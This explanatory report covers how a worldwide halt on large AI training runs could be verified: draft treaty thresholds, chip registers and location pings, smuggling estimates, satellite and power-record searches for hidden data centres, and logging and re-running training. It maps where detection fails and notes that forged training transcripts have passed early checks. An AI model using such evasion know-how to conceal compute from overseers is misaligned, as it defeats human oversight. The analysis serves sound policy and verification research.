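# Policing AI compute worldwide: the surveillance it would need and the danger that surveillance could pose

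## Why limits on AI training raise the question of surveillance

Compute governance is the attempt to control artificial intelligence through the processing power it needs. Its most ambitious form is a worldwide halt, in which governments agree to ban the training of AI models above a certain size and check that nobody breaks the ban. Most people who want a halt fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every intellectual task, because they think its makers could not control it. Much of the difficulty is in the checking, because a government that stops its own companies wants proof that its rivals have stopped too, and a secret project could be in almost any country. The proposals therefore include inspectors, chip registers and rules about what researchers may work on. Critics reply that a system able to catch every violation worldwide would itself be dangerous.

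### What a limit would count

The behaviour of a modern AI model depends on billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. A training run sets these numbers. Computers feed the model huge quantities of text or other data, measure how far its output is from the desired output, adjust the numbers slightly, and repeat. Developers usually refine the model in further, shorter runs, known as post-training. Using the finished model is called inference.

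Compute means processing power, and also the chips that supply it. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. Analysts measure the size of a training run in FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Chips differ a good deal, so analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, named after a data-centre chip made by the American company Nvidia. A hundred H100-equivalents is any collection of AI chips with the same total computing speed as a hundred H100s.

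A model also needs data and algorithms (the methods of training), but these are information that anyone can copy without leaving much to count. Chips are easier to count because they are expensive physical objects that draw a lot of power, and very few firms can make them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt, lists the bottlenecks in a post on cheating. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has around 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced processors inside them. A single Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines needed to make these processors, and two or three companies dominate the market for the specialised memory. MIRI acknowledges that China's own chip industry is a growing exception.

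Regulators can also measure compute before a model exists. Tests of a finished model find only the dangers testers thought to look for. For this reason, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, prefer a compute threshold as the trigger for a pause. They concede that compute is an indirect proxy for risk, and that any fixed number will go out of date as developers learn to do more with less compute.

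### The strictest detailed proposal

MIRI's Technical Governance Team has described in the most detail what a halt would involve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a full draft treaty with commentary. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that aims to include every other state. The two would form an Executive Council, and each would have a veto over the technical body that runs the system day to day.

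The first pillar of the draft agreement is control of chips and what they compute. It sets a low limit on training new models, 10^24 FLOP. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much, and Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that had already exceeded the limit by mid-2025. They chose it partly because nobody can say in advance at what size a model becomes dangerous, and partly to leave a margin in case training methods improve. For further training of models that predate the agreement, the limit is 10^23 FLOP.

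Training runs that use between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need permission. The developer must report the run beforehand, submit the code and an estimate of the compute, and give inspectors supervised access to the data. The run can begin only after on-site inspectors from both the United States and China have approved it in writing. Runs below 10^22 FLOP don't need permission.

A separate rule would require any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a facility that its government has declared and that inspectors can enter. A cluster means chips that sit together or work together over a fast network. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains a later addition to this definition, a cap on memory. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would hand over a register of these clusters with the location, type and number of the chips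 and, where available, their serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, even within its own borders.

Scher and colleagues rate an H100 at 989 trillion FLOP per second. Sixteen of them running continuously at that speed need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24, so an owner who stays under the 16-chip limit cannot practically break the limit on training. Sixteen H100s also cost around $500,000 in 2025, which few private individuals would spend. Scher and colleagues wanted a limit that hobbyists would never cross by accident, so the surveillance falls on companies, universities and governments. It still covers a great many of them, since a cluster of this size fits in a corner of one room.

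The draft's second pillar would restrict research, because limits on chips do not stop people from finding ways to get more capability out of the same number of operations. It would prohibit work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or more efficient, and work that would undermine the monitoring. States would check on one another through interviews with researchers, whistleblower programmes and ordinary intelligence gathering.

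Other proposals set much higher thresholds. Al Ramiah and colleagues give typical figures of 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 FLOP per second for a cluster. The cluster threshold is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, compared with 16 in the MIRI draft, so inspectors would have a short list of giant sites to watch.

### The argument in five steps

The worry about surveillance has a simple structure.

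1. A limit on training works only if someone reliably catches covert training runs.
2. Catching them takes intrusive monitoring of hardware, networks and people.
3. The monitoring must widen as training gets cheaper.
4. Whoever runs the monitoring holds a power that a state, a faction or an official could capture.
5. The capture could be permanent.

The argument took this form in 2023, in an online debate about pausing AI whose participants nearly all thought the technology was dangerous. Its steps can be found in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, the blogger Scott Alexander's summary of the debate. Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause, argued that enforcement becomes harder every year because training hardware keeps getting cheaper and smaller, and that an effective treaty would involve some level of global tyranny. Matthew Barnett thought that an indefinite pause would either collapse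 or need ever more draconian international pressure to sustain it.

How much detection the first step requires depends on what one fears. David Manheim, who favoured regulation, replied to Belrose that most treaties do some good without fully achieving their aims, and if the goal is to slow AI down, a leaky ban may be good enough. But Scher and colleagues hold that one superintelligence, built by anyone, could kill everybody, so they want a regime that never fails. The more one shares their fear, the more the remaining four steps matter, and each of those is disputed.

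Scher and colleagues hope that detection won't have to be intrusive, at least for most people. Their rules apply to clusters that few individuals own, and they say that checks on researchers should use non-invasive means. MIRI's post on cheating, however, argues that if mild checks left other governments in doubt, governments would work out more invasive ones, and leaders who believed that superintelligence meant extinction would accept them. The post calls this "verification at gunpoint". On that account, intrusiveness has no fixed limit, because it rises until the most suspicious party is satisfied.

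The two sides agree more than one might expect about how monitoring could widen. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters, with the size threshold shrinking at the same rate, until ordinary home computers became dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and say that doing so would be morally undesirable anyway. They rely instead on the ban on research to stop the decline, so their plan depends on whether such a ban can hold. The ban would itself require surveillance, since governments would have to watch some people's work to avoid watching everyone's hardware.

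The claim about capture drew the sharpest disagreement. Alexander called it silly to worry about a world dictatorship here. In his view, global treaties fail because states never sign them or because they do not work, and the public would stop supporting a ban once it interfered with their laptops. Manheim added that no arms treaty so far had led to global tyranny. That is true, though no arms treaty has had to control something that might one day run on a laptop. Scher and colleagues, defending their draft, grant that a government could abuse centralised chips, monitored training and lists of researchers, and they propose multilateral control, narrow powers and transparency as safeguards. But they think the present course is worse, because if a company did build a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This comparison does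 not remove the danger of government abuse. It also relies on the possibility of an obedient superintelligence, which they think developers are not on track to achieve.

Barnett worried that a pause on AI might outlast its purpose, and pointed to temporary bans that never ended, such as the one on nuclear tests above ground. A ruler using the monitoring to stay in power for good would be a different and much worse outcome, and the history of long-lived bans is little evidence of how likely it is. Alexander reported that most participants expected any pause to be temporary, since governments would not be willing to take the measures needed once training became possible on a laptop. If that is right, the monitoring regime would break down before it could become permanent. The MIRI draft would stay in force until the danger has passed, potentially for decades.

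### The political situation in late 2026

No worldwide regime for policing AI compute exists as of December 2026. Public accounts of that autumn's diplomacy between Washington and Beijing mention neither training limits nor inspections.

In late September Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a safety channel for AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that a new dialogue had begun. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency, quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, and describes a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments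 would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling the other side. Each government would report on itself, and nothing in the arrangement would let it see what the other's data centres are computing.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, and Xi called for coordination on safety, but the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A day later, Bessent said the two had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation that uses AI. He described no way to check this promise about how AI is used.

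The United States controls compute in order to keep it from China. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent remotely, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Two Chinese ministries objected, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state press, presented the rule as a new source of friction. Export controls of this kind require officials to know where chips go, but they do not give China any assurance about American training runs.

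In the United States, checking is still left to the companies. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments to internal controls, outside evaluation and audits. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, the accord is not a law, and it neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor sets a single method of testing. Auditors under the accord check whether a company's safeguards work, but do not look for models being trained in secret.

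Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist, and proposed approaching it in stages, starting with measures that build confidence between states. An incident hotline is roughly that sort of measure. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official also quoted by VOA, thought the dialogue could help build confidence, but that the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

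## Finding the chips and the hidden data centres

A government that has stopped its own AI companies will want to know how likely it is to catch a rival that has not. That depends on how large a violation it is looking for, how long the violation lasts and how likely inspectors are to notice it. Each of these figures means little without the others. Inspectors who find every site of 100,000 chips may miss every site of 1,000, and learning of a covert training run a year after it ended may be useless if the danger comes from the finished model.

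### What counts as reliable

Inspectors who have a fairly low chance of finding a hidden project in any one year can still have a good chance of finding it eventually if it lasts for years. If the yearly probability of finding it is p, the probability of missing it for n years in a row is (1 − p)^n, so the probability of finding it within n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 30 per cent, inspectors have about a 66 per cent chance of finding the project within three years and a 97 per cent chance within ten.

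A short project is much less likely to be discovered. If the chance of discovery is 30 per cent a year, it is about 3 per cent in any one month. A thousand H100s running at their full rated speed would need about 12 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, the limit on training in the MIRI draft. Real training runs fall well short of rated speed, so this one would probably take a few weeks. With a limit that low, inspectors have little chance of catching the run in progress. They have a better chance beforehand, while someone is collecting the chips and preparing a site, or afterwards, through the people who took part.

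The formula also treats each year as independent, which overstates the chance of finding a site over several years. Analysts who mistake a data centre for a warehouse in the first year will probably do so again in the second. Adding a method that fails for different reasons helps more than repeating the same one. Two independent methods, each with a 30 per cent chance of finding a site in a given year, together have a 51 per cent chance.

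All this concerns one project. If ten projects started and inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of catching each, the chance of catching all ten would be only about 60 per cent. Scher and colleagues want a regime that never fails, so the chance of catching all ten is what matters to them. Under a looser ban, a modest chance of being caught may deter a government that fears the punishment.

### Following chips from the factory

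Inspectors would find it easier to follow a chip from the day it leaves the factory than to look for it afterwards. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, build their analysis in *How to Catch a GPU* around this difference. They split the enforcement of any compute threshold into three sub-problems: making sure that chips already under monitoring do not break the rules ("preventing escape from the control regime"), bringing newly made chips under monitoring ("preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition"), and finding the existing chips that nobody has declared ("detecting hidden capacity").

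Tracking of new chips would start at the few companies that dominate production. TSMC makes most of the processors and does nearly all of the advanced packaging, which joins an AI processor to its memory. No other firm can do this packaging at comparable scale. Inspectors at TSMC's plants, and at those of the three memory makers (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron), could log every chip as it came off the line and follow it through testing and packaging. Officials would then refuse, by default, any shipment to a buyer outside the agreement. A buyer inside the agreement would install the chip in a monitored facility and enter it in a register like the one in the MIRI draft. Someone would have to check periodically that the chip was still there.

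Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work technically. If tracking failed, governments could shut down production altogether, since there are so few plants. Because inspectors would follow each chip, the method works for clusters of any size, though stealing a few chips would be easier than stealing thousands. They don't consider the legal and commercial obstacles, or how the United States and China would check that the other was really enforcing the rules at home. Those are large omissions, since a government that wanted to cheat would have its own officials filling in the register.

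Chips that already exist are harder to track. The nearest thing to a world register is a count that Epoch AI, a research institute, made public in April 2026 with *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the count is based on company disclosures and outside estimates, and it covers who owns the chips, who is often not who uses them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it traces 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 per cent, to the company that owns them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but they are almost certainly H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI equates a million H100-equivalents with about 5 per cent of its total.

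Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat a million as a rough ceiling on the largest cluster that could exist in secret. That is a high ceiling, and the same million H100-equivalents could instead fill more than 60,000 clusters of the smallest size that would need registration under the MIRI draft.

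Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. Epoch's researchers used permits, company documents and satellite images to look for the largest data centres, and the sites they found held about 15 per cent of the total. They did not look for smaller sites and relied on public sources, so a government with access to sales records could do far better.

### What smuggling shows about the leaks

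The US ban on exporting advanced AI chips to China, in force since October 2022, has been the only real trial of chip tracking, though an unplanned one. Smugglers have been getting the chips in anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about a third of China's AI compute and 3 per cent of the world's.

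Epoch's team estimated in two ways how many chips had been diverted to China. They first added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as missing or diverted on the way there, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled that total up to account for undetected cases. Then they estimated the size of the resale market inside China from the number of dealers reporters had counted and how many chips each sold. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000. The medians are fairly close, which is reassuring, but both ranges are very wide, and many of the allegations are still unproven.

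The greatest uncertainty is how much chip smuggling is ever discovered. Epoch's central guess is about a quarter, with a plausible range from 10 to 80 per cent, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. This low figure is the nearest thing available to a measured detection rate for diverted chips. Epoch also notes that catching a smuggler often exposes earlier shipments, so discovery may be late but still thorough.

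The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows what a register can and can't do. According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's own survey found about 86,000 at the company's sites. Comparing the two figures reveals a gap of about 50,000 chips, but not where they went. American prosecutors are investigating, and Megaspeed says that it complies with export law. Trade statistics can reveal similar gaps. A September 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares the $3.8 billion of servers that China recorded as imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 with the $0.6 billion that Malaysia recorded as exports.

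These figures may not apply to a treaty. The smugglers were hiding chips from the American government, and the trade is legal in China once the chips arrive. If China joined an agreement and meant to keep it, its own officials could register most of those chips. But a China that meant to cheat could conveniently start with them, since they are already missing from American records.

### Location checks built into chips

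American legislators want to close this gap with the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. It would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI processors and to tell the government if they suspect that prohibited users have obtained them. To track the chips, companies could let inspectors visit, sign statements about where their chips are, or use a "ping", in which the chip signals its position when it goes online.

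A ping can locate a chip by timing its reply. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its circuits, and the server measures how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip less than 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the location. This is enough to show which country or region a chip is in, but usually not which building.

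The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not confirm his account. It had already released software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and can show which country the chips are in, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026). The same article cites a finding by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, that pings would also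 be the cheapest of the permitted methods.

Congress had still not passed the bill in early December 2026. Its supporters hope to attach it to the annual defence bill, which the president would find hard to veto. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported on 11 November that the Senate's version already contained it, but two days later Newsroom America described it as only under consideration. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) still described it as a proposal on 3 December. Even without the law, Nvidia will require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its tracking technology, according to Reuters' report in The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

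China has reason to dislike such features, and it has already objected to them. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited calls in Washington for tracking functions. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any back door. Such distrust would complicate a treaty. A Chinese official could not easily confirm that a ping from an American chip carries only a location, and an American official would have the same doubt about a Huawei chip. The two sides would need to inspect each other's designs or use a tracking device that neither had built alone.

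A location check tells the system's operator who bought a chip, roughly where it is and when it was last online, but not what it computes. Combined across thousands of chips, however, these records show how much compute a company has, when it is expanding and in which countries, all of which companies treat as confidential. Governments have more at stake, because a map of a rival's data centres is also a list of targets, and strategists who want to deter a dangerous AI project by threatening to sabotage it need such a map. The Act would let officials find a diverted chip but not switch it off, though Foster plans a stricter bill under which advanced processors would need a licence to operate.

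Few private individuals would notice any of this, because they do not own data-centre chips. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards out of their analysis, including whether these could be used to break an agreement.

### Looking for the building

If tracking misses some chips, the remaining option is to search for the site where they are being used. It helps that AI chips turn a great deal of electricity into heat. An H100 draws about 700 watts at full load, and Epoch AI estimates that a whole data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips, because of the other equipment in the servers, the network and the cooling. Published estimates of the total per H100 range from about 1 kilowatt (Koopmanschap and Barten's assumption) to 1.5 kilowatts. At a middle value of 1.3 kilowatts, 100,000 chips need 130 megawatts, 10,000 need 13 megawatts and 1,000 need 1.3 megawatts.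 The 16 chips of the MIRI threshold need about 21 kilowatts, roughly the average consumption of 15 to 20 American homes.

Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a site can get before each search method stops working. They call this compute threshold the method's enforcement breaking point.

Satellites can pick out hidden data centres that draw about 10 megawatts or more. A data centre of 10,000 H100s occupies only about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling equipment normally found on much larger buildings. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with only 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a modest building with an array of towers looks unusual from above. A data centre of 1,000 chips has the same cooling equipment as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, and one of 100 chips uses ordinary air conditioning.

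The 10-megawatt figure comes from one image classifier, which the researcher Joshua Clymer built in 2025. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that this is thin evidence. It shows that detection is possible at 10 megawatts, but a more determined search might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods. That uncertainty matters much more than whether 10 megawatts means 10,000 chips or, at 1.3 kilowatts each, closer to 7,700.

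Aircraft and drones can capture more detail, and from the side as well as from above, but they need permission to enter the airspace or must fly without it. Electricity records can also help find data centres. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, while most businesses use much less at night, so a large flat load stands out in a utility's accounts. But aluminium smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines have flat loads too, and the American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States alone. The records also belong to the utility, which the government may well control in a country that intends to cheat.

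The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's verdicts on sites whose owners make no special effort to hide them. I.e. it is the easy case.

| Method | Access needed | 100,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | None | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Aircraft and drones | Airspace | Works | Works | Partly works | Fails |
| Electricity records | Help from utilities | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Fails |

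When an owner tries to hide the site, they rate all three methods as only partly effective at 100,000 chips and ineffective at every smaller size. They think hiding a 100,000-chip site would be difficult but cannot rule it out. Building permits, sales records and informants help somewhat, but these sources also become less useful as sites shrink, because a small site employs fewer people and attracts less attention. They barely analyse eavesdropping on communications or sensors for sound and vibration, and they expect both to have the same problem.

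These limits look worse beside the thresholds that campaigners have proposed, which Koopmanschap and Barten collect in an appendix. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence for clusters above 10^17 FLOP per second, or about 100 H100s. The physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets its licensing threshold at 10^18, or about 1,000 H100s. The MIRI draft starts at 16 H100s, about one six-hundredth the size of the smallest site that satellites can reliably find. Only the outright caps in the first two proposals, at about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, are high enough for satellites to find the clusters they cover. Enforcing the other thresholds would depend on owners registering their clusters or inspectors tracking the chips to them.

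Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that most of the ideas concern chips already under monitoring, with much less on how to find the rest. They write that if hidden sites aren't found, the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show. They don't conclude that researchers should abandon other work for detection, since progress may be harder there.

They also offer a reason for some optimism. If governments really did track every new chip, they would have to hunt for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. After that, the undeclared stock could not grow, and its chips would age.

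### A test case under the sea

Some people have worried that a state could put an undeclared data centre on the seabed, where cold water would cool it. Small ones exist. Microsoft ran a capsule of 864 servers off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander operates commercial modules off Hainan. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser worked through what it would take to find a much larger one, with 100,000 H100-equivalents and a power demand of 150 to 200 megawatts.

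Heat is a poor clue to a seabed data centre. Satellites have tracked warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometres, but that plant produced about 5,900 megawatts and released the water at the surface in one place. Heat from a seabed site would usually warm the surface by less than the sea's natural variation of a few tenths of a degree. Sound is a little better. The transformers would hum at a steady 100 or 120 hertz, and Teague and colleagues make an order-of-magnitude estimate that a passive sensor could detect this from 5 to 20 kilometres away. For most coastal sites, the sensor would have to be inside the host country's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations also hum at these frequencies, so someone would still have to go and check the source.

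The building work would be much easier to see than the finished site. The capsules are pressure vessels, which few shipyards can make, and only about 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables. Satellites can watch both the yards and the ships. Repairs would also reveal the site. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and many faults of this kind need a technician to unplug a part and plug it back in. Teague and colleagues conclude that a rich state could technically build a seabed site, but that it would be a much harder way to cheat than a site on land.

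This result fits the general pattern that inspectors learn most while chips and equipment are moving, and rather little from a site that is finished and running. An agreement that began after construction would miss the best opportunity for inspection.

### How far a hidden project would get

No search is certain to find every chip and data centre, so another approach is to ask how much damage the undetected ones could do. The most detailed answer is in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release in July 2026 and described its aim as delaying superintelligence until 2040. Under Plan A, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, move almost all existing ones into data centres that both could audit, and then raise the permitted capability of AI together. AI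 would keep advancing throughout, but at a deliberately slower pace.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander summarises the scenario's supplement on covert projects. He wrote some of the scenario's text, so he is not a neutral source. He reports that investigators could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips through customer records and because most data centres are so large. He also reports that if China hid the other 1.5 per cent and used it to train the most dangerous system it could, it would need more than a decade to get a decisive advantage. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, said in an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox that about 99 per cent of AI compute is in large, declarable data centres.

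The supplement's range is a little lower. It assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the agreement and does it well, and that the United States enforces its side competently. On those assumptions it estimates, with 80 per cent confidence, that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the Americans unambiguous proof. In the branch of the scenario that includes a hidden project, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of those are used for AI research, so the hidden project has about 0.5 per cent as much research compute as everyone else.

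The long delay follows from that ratio and from a deliberate choice in the plan. Because a hidden team can use new algorithms that leak, and chips do not leak in the same way, the plan restricts algorithmic progress and lets the open projects advance mainly by adding compute. This keeps the hidden team from catching up by using leaked ideas. The forecasters think a project of this size would very likely be discovered even with present methods, though they are less sure of this than that it would be slow. They expect that by 2040 better technology, including reliable lie detectors, will make them confident of discovery.

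Epoch's central estimate for chips smuggled into China by 2025 is 3 per cent of the world's compute, about twice the 1.4 per cent at the top of the Plan A range. Part of the difference is justified, because a smuggled chip is only a problem for the plan if nobody can find it afterwards, and both governments would be looking. But the gap suggests that 1.4 per cent is not a very cautious upper end, and the forecasters say that their team had differing intuitions and remains quite uncertain.

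Some readers think the plan underrates the threat from a hidden project, because its members could develop algorithms that everyone else had agreed not to pursue, and because half a million chips is a lot of hardware, though not by the scenario's standards. The forecasters reply that the estimate of stolen compute is already rather high, since it leaves out the chance of discovery after the deal begins. They concede that covert projects become much more worrying if the agreement starts late, when AI systems are already doing most of the research.

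Others think the plan overstates the risk of hidden projects. One critic thinks spies would have a more than 70 per cent chance of uncovering such a project, and expects that discovery would lead to bombing, so neither government would try it. He adds that chips may wear out after about five years, so a project that couldn't replace them would run out of working chips. The reply was that two governments frightened of AI will agree on a lower ceiling, but each will still gain by going a little above it.

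These numbers are also hard to apply to a worldwide halt. In Plan A, a hidden project loses because the open projects keep moving ahead of it. Under a ban like MIRI's, the open projects would stop, and 500,000 H100s at full speed could pass the limit of 10^24 FLOP in about half an hour. A hidden stock of chips could therefore matter much more in a halt than in a race, so supporters of a halt need better detection than the Plan A forecasters do, and cannot use "more than a decade" as their margin of safety.

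### Where the search reaches ordinary buildings

If chip tracking covers only data-centre chips, it affects manufacturers, distributors, cloud companies and governments, however low the threshold. At MIRI's threshold of 16, it also affects universities and small firms. Satellites photograph everyone's roofs, but states already photograph one another this way without permission, and the images show only the outside of buildings.

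Searching for data centres by electricity use would involve more of the public as the search extended to smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount. Smelters and cryptocurrency mines also use that much electricity, but inspectors could still visit the doubtful sites. At 1 megawatt, the number of data centres is somewhere between about 1,300 and 30,000, and large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and cold stores look similar in a utility's records. A site using 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 chips, could be hidden among millions of mid-sized commercial customers in the United States alone.

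The more businesses analysts screen, the more false alarms they get. If they examined the records of a million businesses and wrongly flagged only one in a hundred, they would have 10,000 innocent owners to question, perhaps to find a single hidden site. To question them properly, they would need to see inside the buildings or demand an explanation of what the electricity was for.

Physical searches therefore become much harder somewhere between 10 megawatts and 1 megawatt, or very roughly between 10,000 chips and 1,000. Inspectors can look for larger data centres using a list of industrial sites, but for smaller ones they would have to go through the utility bills and premises of ordinary businesses, and they would probably fail. At 16 chips and 21 kilowatts, a search would be close to pointless. A regime with a threshold that low would have to rely on its chip register and, where the register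 had gaps, on people who knew what was in the building.

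## Checking what known data centres are computing

Inspectors could use a register of chips and sites to find the hardware, but not to determine whether a particular machine was training a forbidden model, because a permitted run uses the same chips and differs only in its code and data. The owner could show what the machine was doing by opening everything to inspection, but code, data and finished models are what AI companies and governments most want to keep secret. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check what a machine is computing without exposing these secrets.

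Most designs follow the same steps. The owner keeps a log of what the machines do, along with a cryptographic fingerprint of the log so that the owner cannot rewrite it later without detection. The two sides choose a sample of the logged work and repeat it on computers that both trust. Inspectors also measure network traffic and electricity use to check whether the log leaves anything out.

### Logging the work

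Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a language model, set out the design that later researchers have built on. During a large training run, each chip holds a fragment of the model's parameters, also called its weights. Shavit proposes new firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. The firmware would briefly freeze the chip at random moments, about once every ten days in his worked example, and copy the fragment to the chip owner's storage.

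The firmware would also compute a hash of the copy, a short string of characters that would be different if the copy were changed in any way. Nobody can reconstruct the copy from the hash. The hash would then go into a part of the chip's memory that the owner cannot write to, or to a central server that the inspectors trust.

An inspector examining the chip would see its serial number, any signs of tampering and a list of hashes, which look like random characters. The owner would keep the weights but would have to produce a copy matching each hash and explain how it came to be on the chip. Cryptographers call such a hash a commitment, because it binds the owner to the weights without revealing them.

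Hashing is old and reliable, but the security of the chips is much weaker. Baker, Kulp and colleagues were pessimistic about chip security in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND working paper that drew on 18 expert interviews and was not formally peer reviewed. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant technology. A government cheating on a treaty would have far more money, and unlimited physical access to its own machines. Replacing four million H100s with more secure chips would cost around $120 billion. Shavit proposes physically inspecting chips afterwards, since most attacks on the hardware leave damage that is hard to hide.

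### Re-running a sample

A fragment of weights means little by itself, but it is useful as evidence because training is nearly deterministic. Two runs with the same starting point, the same settings and the same data in the same order produce almost the same weights, and a different run is extremely unlikely to produce them. Shavit would require owners to keep a transcript of each run, containing the settings, the data in order and checkpoints, which are complete copies of the model saved during training.

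At first the inspector would receive only hashes of the transcript. To test the transcript, the two sides would pick pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeat the training from the earlier one and see whether the result was close to the later one. Repeating a few segments would take far less computing than repeating the whole run. The test could not require an exact match, because small differences in hardware make even honest repetitions diverge.

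The test would take place on a trusted cluster, a small group of computers with no outside connection. Baker and colleagues describe how two rivals could both trust it. The inspecting side would supply and guard the computers, so it would know the test was genuine. The inspected side would control the room around them, where it could block radio signals, search people on their way out and limit how much information left. In the strictest version, the inspector would get only a yes or no on whether the transcript was accurate and the run was within the rules. The data, code and weights would stay inside.

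The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a small trial of something similar with the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. They carried out confidential safety tests using protections built into existing chips. Rerunning a model's ordinary use to check the results also looks manageable. Baker and colleagues list six reasons why a model might give different answers to the same question, and find a fairly simple remedy for each.

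Training is harder to check. Researchers have shown that forged transcripts can pass early versions of the test, and others have responded by adding checks, such as requiring the training data to be in a random order that inspectors can confirm. The experiments so far are limited, and nobody has proved that these checks would stop every forgery. Random ordering also doesn't suit reinforcement learning, a common post-training method in which the model generates its training data as it goes.

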